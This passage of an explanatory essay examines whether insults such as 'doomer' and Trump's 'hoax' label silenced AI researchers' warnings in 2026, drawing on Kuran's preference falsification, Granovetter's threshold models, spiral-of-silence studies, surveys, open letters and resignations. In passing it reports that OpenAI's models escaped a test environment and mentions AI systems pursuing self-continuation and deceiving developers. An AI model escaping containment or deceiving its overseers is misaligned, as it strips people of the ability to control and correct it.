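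According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks and his co-hosts spent much of the next All-In episode on the idea that the alarm was an orchestrated "doomer" campaign, and suggested that it was a "psyop". A psyop, or psychological operation, is a military term for an attempt to manipulate what people believe. They connected the alleged campaign to the coming elections and to the competition that AI companies faced from open-source models.

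"Psyop" is a different accusation from "doomer cult", because cult members believe what they say and the people running a psyop needn't. A critic can combine the two by describing cynical leaders with credulous followers, which is roughly how Andreessen had described his bootleggers and Baptists, but the critic then has to show who the cynics are.

On Monday 14 September, Trump took up the theme in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) quotes one of them: "The claim that 'AI is going to take over the World' is a Hoax." He declared himself the "Hoax Buster", called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He grouped the fear of AI with the investigation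 of his campaign's links to Russia, climate change and his two impeachments, all of which he also calls hoaxes.

The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* also reports that he went on to say "we have to be a little bit careful" and that things had to be done "prudently", although that didn't mean stopping an industry. Most people covered by AISafety.info's mildest definition could agree with these later remarks. Huang told the president that the predictions were inconsistent with America's winning the AI race. Even if he is right, that doesn't show the predictions are false.

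Trump's quoted words don't include "doomer" in any of these accounts, but Basu's headline announced a "war on AI doomers" and PJ Media's was *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026). A reader who saw only the headlines would reasonably conclude that the president had adopted the word. His own word, "hoax", was worse because it implies that the people behind it are lying, while a doomer may be sincere and mistaken.

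Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Andreessen had argued in 2023 that such rules would hurt smaller rivals more. Another possible reason is that some executives believe the danger is real, which Trump didn't seem to consider.

His claim that Democrats were behind the panic fits poorly with that month's politics. The Frontier Act, a bill to put independent auditors inside AI companies, came from a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Its supporters ranged from Sanders to Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida.

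A writer for PJ Media, a conservative outlet, thought that calling the warnings a manufactured hoax was "not helpful" when so much was at stake. He compared AI to steamboats, whose accidents killed nearly 4,000 people on the Mississippi river system between 1810 and 1840. People demanded a ban, but Congress instead passed a safety law in 1852 that reduced the accidents without ending them. The comparison suits someone like Marta, who wants tests rather than a halt, but it suits Tom less well. Congress had decades of burst boilers to learn from, and Tom doesn't expect a second attempt with AI.

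*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that two days after the telephone call, Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation had itself been "orchestrated". Brad Gerstner, an investor who often fills in on All-In, complained of "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought hid a political agenda. People who worry about AI do organise. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to help countries slow automated AI research together. But they signed it publicly, and coordination of that kind doesn't show that anyone was pretending to be afraid.

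Trump dismissed the warnings again on 21 September, insisting that robots wouldn't be attacking people any time soon and trying to link the warnings to people whose earlier predictions of death had failed (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas*, 2026). A failed forecast is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but it bears on the AI warnings only if the same people made both predictions. Coxon, who was 27, was probably too young to have made the earlier ones.

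### A divided administration

While Trump was posting with certainty about hoaxes, his officials disagreed over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about an uncontrolled leap in AI's abilities. The source added that "most of the administration is accelerationist". This account comes from one anonymous person in an industry with a stake in the outcome, but it matches what officials had said in May about Cairncross.

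Some officials also had doubts about Sacks. The Wall Street Journal reported on 16 September that Trump officials had "privately researched" him to find out whether he could profit personally from blocking regulation (summarised the next day in Kaloi, 2026, *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*). Sacks had accused Anthropic of frightening people for commercial advantage, and now members of his own side were asking whether he had a similar motive for reassuring them. They had some reason to ask, because he had kept investments in many technology companies while in office, under a White House ethics waiver.

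White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that the president had always listened to a variety of opinions from a variety of experts. Basu found that people inside the AI companies feared that warnings about catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump. Their fear doesn't show that anyone had stopped giving warnings.

By early October The Daily Beast was reporting another rift over AI policy, between Sacks and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in a story listed by Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Trump, meanwhile, had begun to act as though some caution was worthwhile. On 29 September the leading AI companies promised at the White House to police themselves. The promise was voluntary, so it was compatible with his dislike of regulation, but it was hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger was a hoax. He had also announced a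 new job overseeing AI. Washington gossip had mentioned Chamath Palihapitiya, another All-In host, for the post, but on 4 October Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

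## How can a label make people keep quiet?

When a president calls a warning a hoax, people who share the worry learn that he doesn't believe it and that they could suffer for repeating it. His disbelief might change their minds, or they might keep their view but stay quiet to avoid the consequences. An observer can't easily tell which has happened, because either way fewer people give the warning.

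Marta, the invented AI worker who puts her p(doom) at 10% and wants companies to test their models, is at a staff meeting when a colleague says that only doomers support mandatory tests. She can argue with him, say something milder than she believes, or stay quiet. The economist Timur Kuran developed an influential theory of that choice while trying to explain why revolutions take people by surprise.

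### What people think and what they say

The shah of Iran fled in January 1979, sixteen months after a CIA study judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had told close associates that the shah would survive the unrest, according to Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Kuran argues that many Iranians who disliked the government hid it as long as the opposition looked weak, so nobody, including them, knew how many they were. Once some of them protested, it became safer for others to join, and the shah's apparent support collapsed. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) explains the fall of the East European governments in 1989 in the same way.

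Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one you hold privately. Your private preference is the one you would reveal in a secret ballot. In his model, a person with private preference x chooses the public preference y that maximizes R(y) + N(y | x). R is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that other people attach to saying y. N is the value of integrity, which is greatest when y equals x and falls as the difference between them grows.

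The sum leaves out what the government eventually does, because one person's statement hardly affects it. Leaving it out makes sense for an Iranian in a crowd of millions, but less sense for a well-known AI researcher, who has an extra reason to speak because their testimony might change a senator's mind.

Kuran also assumes for simplicity that everyone backs one side or the other completely, whereas people often shift their stated opinions only partway. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing a later book by Kuran, gives the example of someone whose true preference is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. If saying 0 would please everybody she knows, she might say 15. Someone with a p(doom) of 30% could likewise censor herself by saying "maybe ten" instead of keeping quiet.

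The theory is easy to abuse, because anyone with an unpopular opinion can claim to have many secret supporters and treat their silence as proof that they are afraid. Iranians also had to fear a secret police force, while Marta risks a sneer and perhaps the loss of a promotion. She could face the same trade-off, but that doesn't show that a sneer is enough to keep her quiet.

### Learning from others and fearing them

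In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Kuran and Sunstein applied this idea to public fears about health and the environment. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. An availability cascade is a self-reinforcing process in which a belief gains support because people hear it often and because those who disagree with it suffer for doing so.

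Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood beside buried chemical waste. Suppose Ann and Bob say that the waste is giving people cancer. Carol doubts it but agrees aloud because she doesn't want to seem callous. Dan hears all three say so, reasons that they can't all be wrong, and becomes alarmed himself. Dan was trying to learn the truth, but he relied partly on Carol's word, so her fear of disapproval helped change his mind.

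Kuran and Sunstein were mostly worried about needless alarm. Andreessen, who uses the word "doomer", writes in *Availability Cascades* that theirs is the most important idea and paper he has encountered in 20 years. Above his summary he quotes H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians keep the public frightened with imaginary hobgoblins. It is easy to see why the paper would appeal to him, because if warnings about AI spread from Ann to Dan in this way, the number of people repeating them is poor evidence that they are true.

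But a cascade can suppress a worry as well as spread one. Kuran and Sunstein say that every availability cascade comes with an "unavailability cascade", in which people who disagree with the growing consensus stop speaking up. In a footnote they imagine a woman who is convinced that a danger is real but pretends to be calm, because a newspaper columnist who dismisses the danger could damage her career. If enough people did the same, most of a society might ignore a grave risk. They also suppose that global warming is serious but that people treat anyone who says so as a fanatic. Those who agree may then hide their view, which delays the point at which enough of them speak up to get something done. Some AI safety advocates complain that the word "doomer" silences people in the same way.

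Cascades can also be local. A researcher in a Berkeley office might find it awkward to admit that she thinks extinction is a silly thing to worry about, and a founder at an e/acc party might find it awkward to admit being worried about it. People in each group could mistake polite silence for agreement.

### What a word adds

People can disapprove of Marta without a special name for her. Kuran and Sunstein compare approval to a subsidy and disapproval to a tax, and a label makes this tax very easy to impose. Her colleague can say one word instead of explaining what is wrong with the tests.

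Marta, on the other hand, can't get to the tests until she has explained that she hasn't despaired, doesn't expect to die, and likes most technology. Kuran and Sunstein note that people on the less popular side often have to justify themselves at length, and that some keep quiet just to be left alone.

Marta may also have become careful after seeing someone else insulted. Kuran and Sunstein call such caution "reputational insurance". She might even use the word herself. They describe people who criticise a view they privately like in order to win the goodwill of its opponents. We therefore can't tell exactly who disagrees with doomers from who says "doomer".

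Kuran and Sunstein also distinguish misstating what you want from misstating how dangerous you think something is, and they call the second "knowledge falsification". "Decel" is mainly a penalty for stating a policy, and "doomer" is mainly a penalty for stating an estimate. Marta could avoid "doomer" by quoting a lower number than she believes while still arguing for tests, or avoid "decel" by keeping her 10% and saying that regulation isn't really her subject.

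Disapproval doesn't deter everyone. Kuran and Sunstein observe that general hostility can feel rewarding if it brings admiration, or even a leading role, among fellow dissenters. If Marta's friends work in AI safety, an insult from an accelerationist with a large following might improve her standing with them. A word that could silence an engineer at a start-up might therefore encourage a full-time campaigner.

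### A rule for speaking

A simple rule, much cruder than Kuran's model, makes the trade-off easier to follow. A person speaks if

e ≥ k(1 − x)

where e is the value she places on speaking, k is the size of the sanction she would face if she spoke alone, and x is the share of like-minded people who are already speaking. Having company reduces the sanction. If half of the people who agree with her have spoken, she faces only half of k. Solving for x gives her threshold, the smallest share that would persuade her to speak:

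x = 1 − e/k

Suppose that e is 0.6 for Marta and k is 1. She speaks once 40% of the people who agree with her have done so. If "doomer" then catches on and k rises to 1.5, she waits until 60% have spoken, even though her p(doom) and her opinion of the tests haven't changed. If she later leaves the industry and k drops to 0.5, the value she places on speaking exceeds the full sanction, and she'll speak even if nobody else does.

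Much of the mockery comes from people who disagree with her, and they will still be there after everyone who agrees with her has spoken. The rule is therefore too optimistic in implying that the sanction disappears at that point. Similarly, an investor who won't fund one doomer may not want to fund a hundred.

### Ten people at a meeting

Whether Marta speaks depends on how many others have spoken, and the same is true of everyone else. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes what happens when everyone in a group is waiting for somebody else. Its example is 100 people in a square who might start a riot, but ten people at a meeting are enough to show how the model works.

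Suppose all ten are worried about AI. The first will say so even if nobody else does, the second needs to hear one other person say it, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person speaks, so the second does too. That is enough for the third, and eventually all ten have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because someone called her a doomer last week, only the first person speaks. Nobody's beliefs have changed, but the other nine stay quiet because each is waiting for at least two people to speak first.

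The extra sanction needn't be large. Under the rule above, someone who waits for one person in ten to speak when k is 1 has an e of 0.9. Raising k to 1.125 moves her threshold to two in ten, so making the sanction an eighth larger for one person is enough to silence nine.

If one more person willing to speak without waiting for others joins the meeting, two people speak at the start. The two who were waiting for two others to speak then join in, which makes four. That is enough for those waiting for three or four, and soon all eleven have spoken.

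Granovetter gives a general formula. Let r(t) be the share of the group speaking at time t, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. At the quiet meeting F(0.1) is 0.1, because only one person in ten has a threshold of 10% or less, so it stops there. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A visitor to the first meeting would report that the whole staff was alarmed. A visitor to the second would remember one crank.

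The ten people are an illustration. Nobody has measured thresholds like these among AI researchers, and it would be hard to do. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), Sunstein says that we probably don't know our own thresholds, and that people who took part in the Iranian Revolution were amazed that they had done so.

The example also exaggerates how fragile a group is, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, ran simulations in which people usually followed their thresholds but sometimes joined in too early or too late. With errors averaging about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared. Someone who speaks up too early can fill the gap left by the person whose threshold rose, and this becomes more likely as the group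 grows. So one insult to one person probably wouldn't silence a whole profession for long. Such errors would be less likely to offset a sanction that raised nearly everyone's threshold.

Experiments suggest that a single ally makes people less likely to conform. Kuran and Sunstein recall Solomon Asch's experiments of around 1950, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When a group of actors unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer, participants went along about a third of the time, but they did so far less often when one actor gave a different answer. However, the participants had little at stake in the length of a line, and people who care about the subject may be harder to sway.

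### Do people really go quiet?

Communication researchers have studied a similar idea since 1974, when the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the "spiral of silence". As Nekmat (2019) summarises it, people try to judge what most others think, and fear of social isolation keeps them from voicing an opinion that seems to differ. That makes the opinion seem even rarer, so more people who hold it keep quiet.

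*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes et al., 2018) combined 66 studies of more than 27,000 people in total. People were more willing to express a political opinion when they thought others shared it, but the average correlation was only about 0.1. This means that how widely people thought their opinion was shared accounted for about 1% of the variation in their willingness to express it.

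A correlation of this kind doesn't show which came first. People who talk a lot may get the impression that others agree with them, because the others are too polite to object. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, notes that few studies have followed people over time, which is necessary to test a theory about a spiral. He questioned the same people three times about unemployment and compared changes in what they thought others believed with changes in how openly they spoke. The results supported the theory, though the study covered only that topic.

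The small average also comes from ordinary political conversation, where most people have little to lose. The effect could be much larger for people whose jobs depend on what they say. *What Do We Fear?* reports an experiment on the punishments people expected for voicing a minority opinion. Their expectation of a personal attack helped to explain why they spoke more freely in some settings than in others. The label "doomer" might make people expect that kind of attack, more than it makes them feel outnumbered.

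### The label "conspiracy theory"

People also use the insult "conspiracy theory" to dismiss a claim without answering it, and psychologists have tested whether it works. *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016) reports two experiments with Americans who were paid about a dollar each.

In one experiment, Wood asked 150 people to rate how likely various claims were, on a scale from 1 to 5. He told 67 of them that the claims were "conspiracy theories" and the other 83 that they were "ideas". Fifteen of the claims were speculative, for example that the government secretly commits terrorism on its own soil. Both groups gave these an average of 2.46. Another five claims described real events, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments. These averaged 3.34 when called "conspiracy theories" and 3.23 when called "ideas", a difference small enough to be chance.

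People may already have made up their minds about the CIA, so Wood invented a scandal. He showed 802 people a fake news article about Canada's ruling party misusing public money. On a scale from 1 to 7, readers rated the accusations at 4.81 when the headline called them "Conspiracy Theories" and 4.89 when it called them "Corruption Allegations", again too close to rule out chance. The study was big enough to have an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect.

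Karen Douglas, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, suggests in PsyPost's *Psychology study explores how labeling an idea a conspiracy theory impacts its credibility* (2022) that people may call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe, rather than doubting it because of the label. In her team's experiments, too, the label made no difference to belief, according to the British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people from believing it*. Likewise, "doomer" may be most common among people who never took the risk seriously, and may do little to persuade anyone else.

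More openly contemptuous wording may have more effect. When other researchers asked 1,000 Americans about the Kennedy assassination, 48% strongly supported the idea that Lee Harvey Oswald had help when given a neutral statement, but 30% did when given one that dismissed it as an unjustified belief and "just another conspiracy theory". The dismissive version also asked people to agree that the idea was wrong rather than right. Some people tend to agree with any statement they are given, so the insult can't explain the whole difference.

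These experiments are good evidence that a mild label doesn't change beliefs much. We can learn very little from them about silence, because the participants answered anonymously and nobody could punish them for it. A reader might believe the accusations against the Canadian government and still not want to repeat them at dinner. Wood mentions an earlier study of online comments in which people argued hard against having the term applied to them. Very few applied it to their own views, even among those who thought the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. That suggests the term could damage a person's standing, although it evidently hadn't stopped these people from commenting.

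### Climate scientists and "alarmism"

Climate science is a closer comparison to AI, because its experts also give warnings and opponents have long called them alarmists. If the label has made them cautious, their forecasts should tend to be too mild.

Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared earlier projections with what later happened. They found that scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming and had overestimated others less often. They called this tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama". One of their cases was the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which is hard to model and would be very dramatic.

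Fear of being called "alarmist" is only one possible reason for the mild forecasts. Brysse and colleagues emphasise the norms of science, which reward restraint and lead researchers to want stronger evidence for a startling claim than for a dull one. Scientists with those habits would produce mild forecasts even if nobody had insulted them. The big international assessments also need many authors to agree on a text, which is easier when the wording is cautious.

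Lewandowsky and colleagues (2015) argue more directly in *Seepage* that outside attacks affect what scientists say. They suggest that researchers who know the stereotype of the alarmist may play down their findings to avoid confirming it. Each may also wrongly think that most colleagues are less worried, as at Granovetter's quiet meeting. Their example is the apparent slowdown in surface warming after 1998. Opponents of climate policy said that global warming had stopped, and scientists themselves began writing about a "pause" or "hiatus", even in papers that rejected that conclusion.

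This shows that scientists adopted the opponents' vocabulary, but not that they did so out of fear. Temperatures had risen more slowly than many models predicted, and a climate scientist could want to know why without having read any hostile blogs. We also can't observe what the same scientists would have done without the attacks. And if the talk of a pause persuaded some of them that warming had really slowed, they had changed their minds rather than been silenced.

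### Telling silence from changed minds

Suppose fewer AI researchers warn about extinction in public after "doomer" becomes common. The invented numbers below describe 100 researchers before the word spreads and in two possible situations afterwards.

| | Worried, in an anonymous survey | Worried, in public |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 40 |
| After, if the label silenced people | 50 | 20 |
| After, if people changed their minds | 25 | 20 |

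The public column falls by half in both situations, so only the anonymous survey distinguishes them. The invented group already has a gap of ten between the survey and the public column before the label arrives, because some people dislike publicity or have employers who forbid interviews. A gap alone therefore doesn't show that the label made people keep quiet. The gap would have to grow as the label spread, and researchers would have to ask the same people, or at least the same kind of people, the same question each time.

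A private answer has to be anonymous to show what someone thinks. Kuran and Sunstein describe a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to a reporter, so neither audience hears her real view. Similarly, a researcher who tells AI safety friends over a drink that we are all doomed may be trying to please them.

Another sign would be people speaking out once they leave a job. In the rule above, Marta's silence ends when k falls below e. But someone may leave a company because she has changed her mind about it, in which case she wasn't hiding anything before. Or her contract may have kept her quiet through the threat of legal action, without any insult. The evidence is stronger if notes or messages from her time there show that she already held the view, and if she says that ridicule stopped her from speaking.

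People who say they used to keep quiet about a view may not have held it at the time. Sunstein reports that several people recently told him they had never liked diversity programmes and couldn't say so "until now". They may have been misrepresenting their views for years, but disliking those programmes had just become fashionable, so they could also have been adjusting to the new mood.

If the label itself makes people keep quiet, it should have the most effect on those most exposed to it. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would, because they were easier to fire. Similarly, a founder who needs money from investors who say "doomer" should become more guarded than a tenured professor who doesn't, even if both have the same p(doom). The best test would compare how much each of them changed, since founders may have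 been more careful all along. If the professor went quiet just as fast, something other than the label was probably responsible.

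## Did AI researchers say less because of the labels?

Some people who worry about AI have softened or withheld their views about extinction, and a few have admitted it. None of them seems to have blamed the words "doomer" or "decel". Nobody appears to have surveyed AI researchers about self-censorship on this subject, so the evidence comes from essays, open letters, resignations and surveys on other topics.

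### Reluctance before the labels

AI researchers rarely wrote about extinction even before e/acc existed. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction openly and at length. (Krueger now runs Evitable.) They thought the link with science fiction deterred some academics. They also pointed out that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do, which would have kept the subject out of papers even if nobody had been embarrassed by it.

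Critch and Krueger feared that the discussion could deteriorate further. People might stop listening to warnings after too many false alarms, or the subject might become attached to a political party, as climate change had. They therefore recommended that social scientists check "whether AI researchers feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views to each other and to the public. A yearly survey starting in 2020 would have let us compare researchers' answers from before and after "doomer" spread.

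A year later, Yampolskiy (2021) catalogued objections to worrying about AI in *AI Risk Skepticism*. One, which he calls "Keep it Quiet", is that public talk of danger could reduce the field's funding, invite regulation and bring on another "AI winter", a period when money and interest fall sharply. He also gives a longer list of objections to analyse later, which includes "I don't want to make important AI researchers angry at me". Anyone who gives that reason is censoring themselves for fear of a sanction. Yampolskiy doesn't report who gave it or how many people did.

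There were also plenty of insults already in use. Yampolskiy's collection includes "luddite", "fearmongers", "AI weenies" and "AI Apocalypsarians", but not "doomer". A researcher who spoke up in 2021 could already expect somebody to call her a fearmonger, so the newer label may have added little. Still, a short, familiar word is easier to use as an insult than "AI Apocalypsarian".

People worried about AI also put pressure on sceptics. Yampolskiy calls the more extreme sceptics "AI Risk Deniers" and passes on another researcher's suggestion that people who spread misinformation about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) should suffer reputational damage. Some sceptics may have kept quiet as a result.

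### People who held back

In mid-2025, Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the best-known complaint about silence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he writes that many people who understand the danger are "being far too cowardly", especially in Washington. He is criticising what they say, not how politely they say it. By his standard, someone is a coward if she fears that superintelligence will kill everyone but talks about terrorists and bioweapons because that sounds more respectable.

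Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might wipe everybody out.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares adds that the guests told him afterwards how surprised they were, and that they had since spoken more openly at other meetings. This makes it more likely that they were hiding a larger worry at dinner. But we have only his account, he wasn't free to share the details, and the guests may have worked in policy rather than research.

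Soares suspects that people feel uncomfortable about departing from the consensus and mistake that discomfort for evidence that their audience would react badly. At the dinner, the audience was more alarmed than the guests. Someone who had seen strangers online mocking doomers could easily make this mistake by assuming that an official would do the same, but that is a guess about the guests, and Soares's essay doesn't mention "doomer".

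He also describes seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Fear may explain the difference, since they had more to lose by praising a book with that title. But they also had more detailed opinions of their own, and a researcher with a p(doom) of 10% could decline just because she thought the title was wrong.

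People who replied to the essay disagreed about why others hedge. One guess was that they think their real position is unpalatable. Another explanation was that many AI safety people work at AI companies. A third reply came from somebody who put the risk at a more moderate 25% or so. He said he couldn't honestly announce that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed halt might make things worse. He compared himself to an Iranian leftist under the shah, who could have been right that the regime should go and still regretted what replaced it. A listener might think he was hedging out of fear, although he was saying what he believed.

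Two readers said they had held back. One had thought they had to understand everything about AI before admitting they were deeply worried. The other now wished they had been less cautious in public, and partly blamed the messages of caution they kept hearing. The second reader comes closest to describing self-censorship under social pressure, but that pressure seems to have come from people advising caution rather than from insults.

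### What the surveys measured

"Doomer" does appear in Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, as an example of the name-calling that had made online debate about AI tribal. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 answered. In the summary of the results, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. (The detailed table has 77%.)

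Of the respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). Someone who holds both views might rarely mention extinction because they think others already talk about it too much.

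Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the summary, only 21% of respondents had heard of it. That seems inconsistent with the detailed results, in which 37% knew at least a little about the idea and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. On either figure, most respondents knew almost nothing about one of the main arguments for worrying about AI.

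The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should explain these concepts better. Lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject. Either way, these respondents would say little about extinction without hiding their views.

Field asked people what they believed and what they knew, but not what they said in public. The survey therefore can't show that any of them kept quiet.

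AI Impacts' surveys have the same limitation, but they cover two dates. The share of respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance was no lower in December 2024, a year after the OpenAI crisis, than in 2023, so private worry doesn't appear to have fallen. If the same kinds of researchers had become quieter in public over that year, silencing would be a better explanation than a change of mind. But nobody seems to have counted how many spoke in public at either date.

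### Three statements

To show that AI researchers are willing to talk about extinction, people often cite the one-sentence statement of May 2023 first. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Field notes that he considers the probability of catastrophe effectively zero, so he wasn't hiding a worry.

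The statement shows that hundreds of people in the field were willing to mention extinction under their own names when the text was short, did not call for a particular policy and had famous signatures at the top. It came too early to test the label's effect well, because the label was not yet common in the news.

The October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, demanded much more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

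In 2023 the three executives had agreed that a technology might be dangerous, but now they were being asked to support a ban on what their own companies were trying to build. That explains why they didn't sign more simply than a loss of nerve does, although David Sacks had by then been calling people doomers from inside the White House for four months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, was still warning about AI in public that year. An employee of one of these companies would also have been asking the government to stop her employer's main project, which is a strong reason not to sign even if nobody has ever called her a doomer.

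The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is much stronger evidence against silencing. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed it at its launch, and the total later passed 1,300. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. "Decel" is an insult for people who make this kind of request, and the signatories made it publicly three years after the labels entered the news.

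The letter followed the news that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. In the rule for speaking, that incident may have raised e, the value that employees placed on speaking, above a sanction that was still there. The letter also had many signatories, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so an engineer at either firm could be fairly sure that her bosses wouldn't hold signing against her.

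We also don't know how many people wanted to sign and didn't. If fear of the label had cut the number of signatories from 1,500 to 1,100, the published letter would look the same. Colleagues who didn't sign may have been afraid, disagreed with the letter, or never opened the email. None of the signatories seems to have become known for saying that the word "doomer" had kept them quiet until then.

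### Resignations

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and he evidently felt that his job restricted him. But he also told the New York Times that he used to think general AI was decades away and had since shortened his estimate, so for much of his career he didn't have the worry that he later expressed. His resignation also came before the label was common.

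Other researchers explained publicly why they were leaving after the label had spread. Jan Leike wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Leike's post had 6.1 million views, Sharma's about 1 million, and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 more than 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon benefited from a public backlash against data centres that had barely begun when Sharma left. The view counts measure the size of each audience and don't show that Coxon was braver than Leike, or that insiders had been silent before him.

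Coxon had trained models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but tell him privately that they are afraid.

This is the most direct testimony that people inside the companies soften what they say, and Coxon was well placed to hear it, but he named nobody. Someone who wants to "sound sensible" may be afraid of looking like a crank, and the label "doomer" could add to that fear. But both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so an executive might choose mild words to avoid alarming investors. Private remarks to worried colleagues also aren't always more honest than public statements.

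Coxon had other explanations for his colleagues' behaviour. He said many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake, in which case they had no fear to hide. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the danger but felt forced to continue because somebody less careful might get there first. He asked researchers still at the companies whether they would stay quiet because progress felt inevitable, which would be a reason for silence even if nobody ridiculed them.

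Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly wrote that his former colleague Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also publicly supported Coxon's account.

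So people could say this at Anthropic and keep their jobs, at least for the moment. Hubinger had been publishing research for years on how AI systems might deceive their developers, so his worry would not have surprised anyone who followed his work. Hubinger, Marks and Benton may therefore not all have been followers in Granovetter's sense, people who speak once somebody else has gone first.

The same is true of Bilal Chughtai, an AI safety researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind around the same time. He wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent this might be running out, according to HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax*. Anyone who knew his job title could already tell that he took the risk seriously. His resignation is good evidence that he was willing to speak in September 2026, but it doesn't show whether he had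 held back before. Neither he nor Coxon is known to have mentioned a fear of being called a doomer.

Amodei also responded to Coxon. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and complains that he planned to keep building anyway. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sacks had accused his company of fear-mongering eleven months earlier, but this had clearly not frightened Amodei into silence.

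But he runs the company and had been warning about AI for years, so he had much less to fear from a label than a junior engineer would. If the word "doomer" had silenced such an engineer, we would probably never hear of it. Two days after the essay, Trump called such warnings a hoax. It is too soon to tell whether researchers have become more careful since.

### Other reasons to say little

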